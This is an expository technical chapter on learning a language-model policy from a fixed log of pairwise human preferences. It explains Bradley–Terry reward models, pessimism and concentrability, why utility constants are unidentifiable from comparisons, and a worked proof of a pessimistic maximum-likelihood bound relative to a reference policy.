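# Why comparison data needs coverage of utility differences relative to a reference policy

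## Choosing a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers collect many of these judgements, fit a numerical score that agrees with them, and train the model towards answers that score highly. Researchers in robotics and recommender systems also use comparisons, since most people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to grade either one or produce the ideal one.

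Sometimes the labelling budget has run out, and someone has to choose the model's behaviour using only the comparisons already collected. How good that choice can be depends on which pairs were compared, and this dependence differs from the one for data with numerical scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of comparison data from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, answered Jacob Zuma. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a current source. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's.

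### The log, the policy and its value

The prompt is the *context* $x$, and an answer is an *action*, $a$ or $b$. Each row of the log records a context, two actions and which action won. It contains no score for either action and no judgment of any other action. In the *offline* setting, the learner has only this log. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes this setting as a boundary case in which the analyst cannot change the assignments that produced the log, as with observational data in economics, but still wants a decision rule that performs well. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical reason to study this setting for preferences: human feedback is expensive and slow to obtain.

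A *policy* $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each context, so a language model is a policy. *Utility*, $r(x,a)$, is the unknown number that measures how good action $a$ is in context $x$; most papers call it reward. The value of a policy is its expected utility,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,a)],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of contexts. If an answer to one prompt has no effect on which prompt comes next, the problem is a *contextual bandit*. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, start from this case because it matches the labelling for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, whose labellers ranked several answers to one prompt at a time. (A ranking of $K$ answers splits into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a log of pairs is general enough.)

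Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has utility 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0. A model that gives the first with probability 0.8 and the second otherwise has value 1.2 on this prompt. To judge this value, theorists compare the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with a *comparator policy* $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ and call $J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi)$ the *sub-optimality*. If the comparator always names Ramaphosa, the sub-optimality is 0.3. The comparator may be the best possible policy, or a weaker one for which the log contains better evidence.

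### From utilities to labels and back

The usual link between utilities and labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have utilities of 1.5 and 0, the better one wins 82% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the gap, so adding a constant to every utility does not change these probabilities. It makes two strong assumptions, that all labellers share one utility function and that noise depends only on the gap. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as subjective and heterogeneous, so a real log will probably fit the model only roughly.

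To get back from labels to utilities, learners use *maximum likelihood estimation*. They pick the utility function under which the observed winners were most probable,

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, a_i^{\text{win}}) - r(x_i, a_i^{\text{lose}})\big).$$

If 100 people judge a pair of answers and 75 prefer $a$, the log-likelihood for a gap $\Delta$ is $75\log\sigma(\Delta) + 25\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. Its derivative, $75 - 100\,\sigma(\Delta)$, is zero where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75$, so the estimate is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Three votes out of four give the same estimate. But if the two answers are equally good, the probability of a split at least that favourable to $a$ is 5/16 with four votes and less than one in a million with 100. If all four votes go to $a$, the likelihood keeps rising as $\Delta$ grows, so there is no finite estimate unless the learner limits the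 size of the parameters in advance, as Zhu and colleagues do.

People rarely compare the same two answers many times, so we have to use comparisons of some pairs to learn about others. The simplest way to do this is to assume *linear utility*, $r_\theta(x,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,a)$, where $\phi(x,a)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers that describe the action in its context, and $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ weights. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is then $\sigma(\theta\cdot[\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)])$, and maximum likelihood is logistic regression on feature differences.

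A trained network can supply the features $\phi$. A language model without its last layer turns a prompt and an answer into a vector, which Liu and colleagues report has 768 entries for the small GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. If developers freeze that network and train only a new last layer with a single output, that layer's weights are $\theta$ and the utility is exactly linear. Developers usually do not freeze the network, however. Liu and colleagues describe reward models whose developers train all the parameters together, and Zhu and colleagues say that they hold $\phi$ fixed for the sake of the theory. Theorems about linear utility therefore apply to a simplified version of a real reward model.

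Two features are enough for the South African example. The first is 1 if the answer names the right president, and the second is 1 if it advises the user to check a current source. GPT-4's answer is $(1,1)$ and Flan-T5-XXL's is $(0,0)$. With $\theta = (2, -0.5)$, meaning that labellers value accuracy and slightly dislike the advice, the utilities are 1.5 and 0, as before.

### Maximising an estimate finds its errors

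Now suppose every pair in the log is like this one, with a correct answer with the caveat compared against a wrong answer without it. The labels determine the sum of the two weights, about 1.5, but not the individual weights. The weights $(-0.5, 2)$ fit just as well as the true ones. Under them, a wrong answer with a caveat, $(0,1)$, scores 2, the highest of any answer, although its true utility of $-0.5$ is the lowest. A policy that maximises the fitted utility would give the wrong answer, Zuma, and tell the user to check.

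That log has no information on the split at all. Thin data do similar damage by chance, and the mechanism is easiest to see in *reward-labelled* data, where each row records one action together with a noisy measurement of its utility. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, worked through the case of a single context. Write $\hat r(a)$ for the average of the $N(a)$ measurements of action $a$, $a^*$ for the comparator's action and $\hat a$ for the action with the highest average. Then

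$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) = [r(a^*) - \hat r(a^*)] + [\hat r(a^*) - \hat r(\hat a)] + [\hat r(\hat a) - r(\hat a)].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat a$ has the highest average. The first bracket is zero on average, because $a^*$ does not depend on the data. The last bracket is not zero on average, because the learner picked $\hat a$ partly because of the noise that raised $\hat r(\hat a)$. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*.

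The error can be large. Suppose each measurement has standard deviation 1, and $a^*$ has utility 0.5 and 100 measurements, so its average is typically off by 0.1. Twenty other actions have utility 0 and one measurement each. The largest of those twenty measurements averages about 1.87. In all but roughly one log in a thousand, the learner chooses one of these actions over $a^*$, and it estimates that action's utility at nearly 1.9 on average, although the true utility is 0.

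This can happen even when the log has plenty of data on the best action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, proved that for every log size from 500 upwards, there is a problem where the best action makes up at least 90% of the log, yet choosing the action with the highest average has an expected loss of nearly 0.3 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. In their informal illustration, the best action always gives a utility of 1/2, while another action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the log contains the other action only once, there is a one in four chance that its recorded utility is 1, in which case the rule picks the worse action.

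Zhu and colleagues extended the point to comparisons by constructing a problem with linear utility and four actions. In it, the policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood utility loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the log contains. One constructed problem doesn't show how often real training goes wrong in this way, but the result is consistent with what people who train language models have seen. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which the true reward first rose and then fell as a policy kept optimising a learned reward. A language model can produce far more answers than any log contains, so optimisation has many chances to find an overrated one.

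### Pessimism

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the standard remedy as the principle of choosing the policy that acts optimally in the worst world consistent with the data. Without such caution, they argue, a guarantee may require a dataset that is informative about the value of every policy, because the learner can end up choosing any policy whose value it overestimates.

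With reward labels, pessimism takes the form of a penalty. The rule that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse picks the action with the largest $\hat r(a) - b(a)$, where

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

$|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ sets the tolerated chance of error. With two actions and $\delta = 0.1$, an action with 900 measurements and an average of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.045, which leaves 0.455. If the other action has one lucky measurement of 1, its penalty is 1.36, which leaves $-0.36$, so the learner chooses the first action.

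The argument for the rule is short. If every estimate lies within its penalty of the truth, then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2b(a^*).$$

The outer steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step uses the way the learner chose $\hat a$. The loss relative to $a^*$ is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about $a^*$, however uncertain the other actions are. This bound holds for every action $a^*$, whether or not it is optimal. With comparison data, the learner instead subtracts the value of a reference policy and takes the worst case over all utility functions consistent with the labels.

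### Single-policy concentrability

For reward-labelled data, the uncertainty about the comparator depends on how often its actions occur in the log. The standard measure is *single-policy concentrability*, the largest ratio of comparator frequency to data frequency:

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{x,a} \frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(x,a)},$$

where $\mu(x,a)$ is the share of the log that the pair $(x,a)$ makes up.

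Suppose a log has 10,000 rows on two equally common prompts. The comparator's answer to the first prompt fills 40% of all rows, and its answer to the second fills 5%. The ratios are $0.5/0.40 = 1.25$ and $0.5/0.05 = 10$, so the concentrability, which is the largest ratio, is 10. Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the loss of the pessimistic rule against an optimal comparator, up to constants and logarithms, by $\sqrt{S(C-1)/N} + S/N$, where $S$ is the number of contexts, $C$ the concentrability, and $N$ the number of rows. Here that is about 0.04. Now suppose another answer to the second prompt fills only 0.1% of the rows. A policy that always gave it would have a ratio of 500. Many earlier analyses required good coverage of every policy, so they would have had to use that ratio, which gives 0.32 in the same formula. The rare answer doesn't affect the pessimistic rule's bound unless the comparator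 uses it. If the comparator's answer never appears in the log, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Pessimism is not the best rule for every log. With a single context and a concentrability $C$ of at least 2, no method can improve on a worst-case loss of order $\sqrt{C/N}$. The pessimistic rule attains this up to a logarithmic factor. If $C$ is below 2 instead, the optimal action makes up more than half the log, and a learner who knows this can copy the most frequent action, with a loss that shrinks exponentially in $N$. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no choice of $\delta$ makes the pessimistic rule optimal in both ranges, though this conflict disappears with two or more contexts.

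### Three policies called "reference"

Papers on preference learning use the word "reference" for policies with quite different jobs.

| Job | Term | In the literature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learner subtracts its expected utility before measuring uncertainty | reference policy | $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ in Zhan and colleagues; the "reference vector" $v$, its counterpart in feature space, in Zhu and colleagues |
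| The learner tries to match its value | comparator policy, $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ | "target policy" in Zhan and colleagues; "reference policy" in a remark by Zhu and colleagues |
| Training penalises departures from it | anchor policy | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in Liu and colleagues |

Developers train language models to maximise expected learned utility minus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the anchor, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The anchor is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and before any training on preferences.

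One model can fill more than one of these roles. Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two distributions that produced the logged answers as the reference whose value is subtracted. If a team generated those answers with its fine-tuned model and then anchors training to the same model, that model is both the reference and the anchor. The two roles still have different effects: if utility were known, the choice of reference would not change which policy is best, but the anchor would still pull the policy towards itself.

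Comparison data requires subtracting a reference because each row records only which of two answers was preferred. In a reward-labelled log, each appearance of the comparator's answer comes with a measurement of that answer's utility, so it makes sense to count appearances. In a comparison log, each appearance gives only the result of one comparison with one other answer. What must such a log contain for a learner to match a given comparator?

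## What comparisons reveal about utility

Some facts about utility stay hidden however many labels a log contains. Suppose two answers to a prompt have utilities 3 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better one wins with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. If their utilities were 103 and 101, it would still win with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. The same cancellation happens for any function $c(x)$ of the context:

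$$\sigma\big([r(x,a) + c(x)] - [r(x,b) + c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states as a formal proposition about reward models that comparisons determine utility only up to an additive constant. The constant can differ between contexts, so a log with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 constants undetermined unless the learner makes an assumption that links the prompts.

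We could not learn either answer's utility by collecting more labels on this pair. With a million labels, the estimated gap would almost certainly lie within 0.01 of the true value, 2, but the utilities (3, 1) and (103, 101) would still fit the labels equally well. Statisticians say that data *identify* a quantity if the probability distribution of the data determines it, so that an unlimited sample would reveal it. Here the log identifies the gap between the two utilities but not the utilities themselves.

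Comparisons don't reveal utility levels because they depend only on the difference between two items' utilities, and replacing a win-or-lose label with a more detailed report of that difference would not change this. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) also analyses judges who report a noisy number for the difference. Even a reported gap of exactly 2 would fit any two levels that are 2 apart, whereas a number for a single item would give information about its level.

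Win-or-lose labels identify the size of a utility gap only because labellers make mistakes at a rate that depends on the gap. An answer that is better by 0.1 wins 52% of the time, and one that is better by 2 wins 88% of the time. A judge who never made mistakes would choose the better answer every time in both cases, so the labels would reveal only which answer was better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that noisy comparisons of this kind are for this reason more informative than noiseless ones, given unlimited data. The result depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form. It also requires a known amount of noise, since doubling both the noise and every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Bradley–Terry formula above sets the noise scale to 1, which defines the unit of utility.

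### The comparison graph

A log can reveal the utility gap between two actions even if it never compares them directly. Its comparisons form a graph, with a node for each action in a context and an edge between any two actions the log compares. The log identifies the gap between two actions whenever a path of edges connects them, because the gaps along the path add up. For example, a log might cover five answers, A to E, with equal numbers of A–B, B–C and D–E comparisons. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 0.5, then A is better than C by 1.5.

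No path leads from A to D. If D is better than E by 2, both of these lists of utilities give the right probability for every logged pair:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Fit 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The best answer is D in Fit 1 and A in Fit 2. The log leaves one constant undetermined for each connected group of answers. This context has two groups, so the choice of constants changes which answer looks best.

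The *graph Laplacian* expresses this in matrix form. Write comparison $i$ as a vector $z_i$ with $1$ in the position of one action, $-1$ in the position of the other and $0$ elsewhere. Then

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

for the five answers. For any list of numbers $v$, one for each action,

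$$v^\top L v = \sum_{\text{pairs } \{a,b\}} w_{ab}\,(v_a - v_b)^2,$$

where $w_{ab}$ is the share of comparisons that are between $a$ and $b$. Every term is a square, so the total is zero only if $v$ has the same value at both ends of every edge, and therefore throughout each connected group. The lists with this property make up the *null space* of $L$. In the example they are the combinations of $(1,1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1,1)$. Adding any of them to the utilities changes no logged probability, and subtracting twice $(0,0,0,1,1)$ turns Fit 1 into Fit 2.

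If the log also contained comparisons of B with D, the graph would be connected and the null space would shrink to the multiples of $(1,1,1,1,1)$. Shah and colleagues assume a connected graph for this reason, and they remove the remaining degree of freedom by requiring the utilities to sum to zero. Like Zhu and colleagues, they also bound the utilities in advance, because the worst-case error would otherwise be unbounded.

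If the graph is connected, unlimited labels would reveal every utility gap, but a finite log gives only estimates. Their precision depends on the number of paths and the number of labels on each edge. A later section measures this precision with a quantity called effective resistance.

Comparison logs for language models are usually poorly connected. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that developers typically have about $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers, with each answer in only one comparison. The graph then consists of $N/2$ separate edges, each with its own free constant. They contrast this with a chatbot arena, where people vote between answers from competing language models and the nodes are the models. In the arena data they cite, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over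 26,000 per model. This data is enough to estimate a separate score for each model. A reward model, however, has to score answers that appear in no comparison, and it can do this only if something other than comparisons connects them to the answers in the log.

### Directions of $\theta$ that the log identifies

Features provide that connection. With linear utility, let $z_i$ now be the feature difference $\phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i)$ of the $i$-th logged pair. The *difference covariance*

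$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top$$

takes the place of the Laplacian. Zhu and colleagues note that the two matrices are equal in a single context with one-hot features, meaning that each action has its own feature, which is 1 for that action and 0 for all others.

Suppose we move the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + u$. The predicted utility gap for pair $i$ changes by $u\cdot z_i$, and

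$$u^\top \Sigma\, u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (u\cdot z_i)^2.$$

If no logged feature difference has a component along $u$, a move along $u$ leaves every logged probability unchanged, so no number of further labels on the same pairs could detect it.

This condition is necessary for learning an individual weight, but not sufficient. In the South African example, every logged difference was $(1,1)$. Changing only the accuracy weight, a move along $(1,0)$, changes the predicted probabilities, but an opposite change in the weight on advice to check a current source cancels the effect. To identify $u\cdot\theta$ from the log, $u$ must be a weighted sum of the logged feature differences. The same rule applies to a new pair of answers, with their feature difference as $u$.

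Suppose the log also has comparisons from another prompt, between two correct answers of which only one has the advice. Their feature difference is $(0,1)$. With the true weights, $(2, -0.5)$, the answer with the advice wins 38% of the time, so with enough labels the learner can infer that the advice has weight $-0.5$. Since the weights sum to 1.5, the accuracy weight must be 2. The learner can now work out that a wrong answer with the advice has utility $-0.5$, although no such answer appears in the log. It can do this without a path in the graph because the prompts share features. This works only if the weights are the same for both prompts, which these labels do not test.

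If both answers in every logged pair have the same value of some feature, that feature cancels out of the utility difference, and the comparisons cannot determine its weight. Liu and colleagues mention the simplest case, a constant feature, whose weight adds the same amount to every utility. Features of the prompt, such as its topic or length, also cancel. Their weights contribute only to $c(x)$, so they cannot affect which answer to a prompt scores highest.

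Features of the answers can also cancel because of how the developers collected the data, which is more dangerous. Suppose every logged answer is in English, and one feature is 1 for English and 0 for any other language. The log contains no information about that feature's weight, but a policy could answer in French. Whether the fitted utility favours the French answer then depends on a weight that the labels do not constrain.

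### What normalisation can and cannot fix

Zhu and colleagues require the entries of $\theta$ to sum to zero so that $\theta$ can be identified from the log. With one-hot features, each weight is the utility of one action, so adding the same number to every weight shifts all utilities equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The requirement fixes this shift without ruling out any pattern of gaps. If the graph is connected, the shift is the only thing about the utilities that cannot be identified from the log.

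For other features, requiring the weights to sum to zero can do harm. The true weights in the South African example sum to 1.5, and this sum is the utility gap between the two logged answers. Forcing it to zero makes the model predict that each answer wins half the time, when the correct one wins 82% of the time. The requirement doesn't remove the original ambiguity either, because $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ both satisfy it and give identical predictions for the log. It is safe when the features of every action in a context have the same total, as one-hot features do, because an equal shift in all weights then changes every utility in that context by the same amount.

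A learner can instead choose the smallest $\theta$ among those that fit the labels best. This works for any features and does not change the fitted probabilities, but it is only a convention and gives no information about the weights that the logged comparisons do not determine.

### Uses that tolerate the missing constant

Whether the remaining freedom is a problem depends on what the learned utility is for. Skalse and colleagues give a general test. Treat the data source as a function $f$ that turns a utility function into a distribution of data, and the application as a function $g$ that turns a utility function into the output we want. The data suffice for the application if, for any two utility functions,

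$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2).$$

In words, utility functions that the data cannot tell apart must all lead to the same output.

If the comparisons connect all the actions within each context, the utility functions that fit equally well differ only by some $c(x)$. Choosing the best action in each context passes the test, because adding the same number to every candidate's utility does not change their order. Sampling many answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score passes for the same reason. The constant also drops out when training penalises departures from an anchor policy. Direct preference optimisation, a method covered later, uses this to eliminate a term that is hard to compute.

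Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only needs to order answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true utility would do. The correct order is enough to pick the best answer to a prompt, but not to choose between two policies when one is much better on some prompts and the other is slightly better on the rest, because that choice depends on the sizes of the utility gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons within each prompt identify those sizes, though not the constant added to each prompt's utilities.

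### Uses that need the constant

Suppose a customer-service model can either send its best answer or pass the question to a person, which has utility 0. If its two possible answers have utilities 3 and 1, the model should send the better one. If their utilities are −1 and −3, it should pass the question on. In both cases, the better answer would win 88% of comparisons, so comparing the answers cannot show whether the model should send one. Developers could fix this by including "pass to a person" among the options that labellers compare. Skalse and colleagues prove a related result for tasks with several steps. If people compare all possible fragments of behaviour, including an empty fragment whose total reward is zero by definition, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step.

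Combining several reward models can also go wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) warns that taking the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own $c(x)$. For example, if one model gives answers A and B scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1, the minimum scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores does not affect how well it fits the labels, but the minimum scores become 3 and 1, so A wins. Averaging is safer because the constants combine into a single constant for the prompt. In this example, A has the higher average both before and after the change.

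*Helping or Herding?* addresses this by adding a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. With a flexible enough model, a pair with a gap of 2 gets scores close to 1 and −1. Different reward models then have roughly the same zero point, so taking the minimum of their scores is meaningful. But this zero point is the midpoint of whichever pair the developers collected. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones, each with a gap of 2, would both get scores near 1 and −1, so the penalty would not help the customer-service model decide when to pass a question on.

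Adding utilities can rank options wrongly when the number of terms varies. Suppose one reply to a user has utility 2, while a two-reply exchange has utilities 0.5 and 1, for a total of 1.5, so the single reply is better. Adding 1 to the utility of every reply changes the totals to 3 and 3.5, and the longer exchange now looks better. If the learner compared each reply only with alternatives at the same point in the conversation, the logged comparisons are consistent with both sets of utilities.

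Dividing a limited budget among prompts sometimes requires knowing each prompt's constant. Suppose an expert has time to improve the answer to one of two prompts. If improving it means replacing the logged worse answer with the logged better one, the gain is a utility gap within a prompt, which the log identifies. If the expert would instead write a new answer of known utility 4, the gain is 4 minus the utility of the current answer, which depends on the unknown constant. One reliable numerical rating for each prompt, on the same scale as the utilities, would supply that constant. This is an instance of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone if each resolves something the other leaves open.

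### Comparing answers to different prompts

Labellers could also supply the link between prompts by comparing an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. Zhu and colleagues remark that their analysis extends easily to such comparisons, and Sun and colleagues study them in detail. The model for answer $a$ to prompt $x$ and answer $b$ to prompt $x'$ is

$$P\big((x,a) \text{ beats } (x',b)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x',b)\big).$$

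If $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ differ, they no longer cancel. The new labels add edges between prompts in the comparison graph. If the answers to each of 100 prompts already form a connected group, 99 well-chosen cross-prompt pairs can join all the groups, which reduces the 100 free constants to one. With linear utility, the prompt features no longer cancel either, so the log can provide information about their weights. The last constant remains, so the data for the customer-service model would still need a comparison with passing the question on.

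This requires a strong assumption about annotators. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by supposing that each prompt-answer pair has one fixed utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator picks the pair with the larger total. The difference between the two biases must follow a standard logistic distribution. For cross-prompt labels, these conditions must also hold across different prompts. An annotator must be able to place an answer about South African politics and a poem on a single scale, and make mistakes at a rate that depends only on the difference in their utilities.

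Labellers may instead give credit for difficulty, and prefer a decent attempt at a hard proof to a correct answer to a trivial question, even if the trivial question's answer was more useful to the person who asked. If they subtract an expected standard $m(x)$ for each prompt, cross-prompt labels identify $r(x,a) - m(x)$ instead of $r(x,a)$. We cannot detect this from comparisons within a prompt, because $m(x)$ cancels there, as $c(x)$ does.

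Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. These comparisons tend to have larger utility gaps, so labellers make fewer mistakes. Suppose the utilities of answers to a prompt and the average utilities of prompts are both normally distributed with variance 1. The gap between two answers to the same prompt then has variance 2, and labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model pick the better answer about 73% of the time. For answers to different prompts, the gap has variance 4, and labellers pick the better answer about 78% of the time. But larger gaps are not always better, because the paper's bound on the error in an estimated gap includes a factor of $1/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is a win probability. This factor is 4 for an even match and about 101 when one side wins 99% of the time.

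The researchers tested cross-prompt comparisons, which pair answers to different prompts, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and fine-tuned versions of all three. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing "golden" reward models labelled 40,000 pairs in place of human annotators, with simulated noise. The researchers trained new reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of many sampled answers to each test prompt, and scored the choices with the golden models. Training on cross-prompt pairs gave better results than training on same-prompt pairs, especially when the two answers to each prompt were close in quality. Cross-prompt comparisons added much less when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the best and worst of ten answers.

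Choosing the best answer to a prompt does not depend on $c(x)$, so this test did not measure whether the new models had learned the constants. The improvement probably came from better estimates of how features of the answers affect utility. The experiment also could not show whether people can compare across prompts, because a golden model gives each prompt-answer pair a single number, and the simulated noise depended only on the gap between those numbers. If the golden models were themselves trained on comparisons within prompts, as reward models usually are, then the levels of their scores across prompts were partly arbitrary, and the new models learned from labels based on those levels.

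## Why a reference must be subtracted

A pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on each policy's value. Comparisons leave the level of utility undetermined, so they can only give a lower bound on how much better one policy is than another. The learner therefore fixes a reference policy and looks for the policy with the largest lower bound on its improvement over that reference.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

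Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for linear utility, which they call pessimistic maximum likelihood. It starts like ordinary reward modelling, by fitting weights $\hat\theta$ to the labels, with a limit $B$ on their length. It then forms the set of weights that remain plausible,

$$\Theta = \{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le f\}, \qquad \|u\|_M = \sqrt{u^\top M u}.$$

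Here $\Sigma$ is the difference covariance, $f$ is a radius and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. Since $u^\top\Sigma u$ is the mean squared change in the predicted utility gaps when the weights move by $u$, the set contains roughly the weights whose predictions on the logged pairs are within a root-mean-square distance $f$ of the fitted ones. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the logged pairs measure often and wide in the others. Without $\lambda$, it would be unbounded in any direction that no logged pair measures.

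Next, the algorithm scores every policy by its worst case over this set. Let $\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of the actions that $\pi$ takes, so that the policy's value is $\theta\cdot\phi(\pi)$. The algorithm subtracts a fixed *reference vector* $v$ and computes

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\, \theta\cdot(\phi(\pi) - v) = \hat\theta\cdot(\phi(\pi)-v) \;-\; f\,\|\phi(\pi)-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

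If $v$ is the average feature vector of some policy, the first term is the estimated lead over that policy. The second term is a penalty equal to the most the lead could fall as the weights vary within the ellipsoid. I call the norm in the penalty the *uncertainty norm*. The algorithm returns the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest score.

### How large the radius must be

The method works only if the true weights $\theta^*$ lie in the ellipsoid. Zhu and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

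$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. The algorithm uses the right-hand side as its radius $f$.

The radius grows with the number of weights, $d$, because each weight adds a direction in which noise can move the estimate. A last layer on LLaMA 7B has about five times as many weights as one on the small GPT-2, so it needs about five times as many comparisons for the same bound, other things equal. A smaller $\delta$ also enlarges the radius, but only logarithmically.

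The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible utility gaps. If feature vectors have length at most $L$, utilities lie between $-LB$ and $LB$, and gaps between $-2LB$ and $2LB$. This gives

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

(The lemma as printed has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof uses $2LB$.) When one answer nearly always wins, a large change in the gap hardly alters the labels, so the labels measure the gap poorly. As $LB$ rises from 1 to 3, $\gamma$ falls from about 0.105 to about 0.0025, and the same radius requires roughly 1,800 times as many comparisons. This is the worst case, and most pairs in a real log probably have gaps well inside the permitted range.

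The last term, $\lambda B^2$, comes from making the ellipsoid finite. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing $\lambda$ so that the two terms under the root are equal, which makes both $\lambda$ and $f^2$ shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

### The guarantee in four lines

Their Theorem 3.2 bounds the loss relative to a comparator policy. With the constant that its proof gives, the bound is

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2f\,\|\phi(\pi_{\text{tar}})-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

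The radius $f$ depends on the amount of data and its noise. The norm depends on which pairs the data contain and, as with reward labels, on only one policy, the comparator. The theorem holds for any $v$ and any positive $\lambda$.

To prove it, let $g(\pi) = \theta^*\cdot(\phi(\pi)-v)$, the true value of a policy minus the reference value. If $\theta^*$ lies in the ellipsoid, then

$$\begin{aligned}
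J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) &= g(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - g(\hat\pi)\\
&\le g(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\\
&\le g(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{tar}})\\
&\le 2f\,\|\phi(\pi_{\text{tar}})-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The equality holds because $\theta^*\cdot v$ appears in both terms and cancels. The next line follows from pessimism, because $\hat J$ is a minimum over a set that contains $\theta^*$ and so cannot exceed $g$. The line after that holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score of all policies, including the comparator. In the final line, $\underline\theta$ is the weight vector that gives the comparator its worst case, and the remaining difference is $(\theta^*-\underline\theta)\cdot(\phi(\pi_{\text{tar}})-v)$. Both weight vectors lie within $f$ of $\hat\theta$, so they are at most $2f$ apart, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound.

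The reference therefore has no effect on the quantity we want to bound, but it can have a huge effect on the bound.

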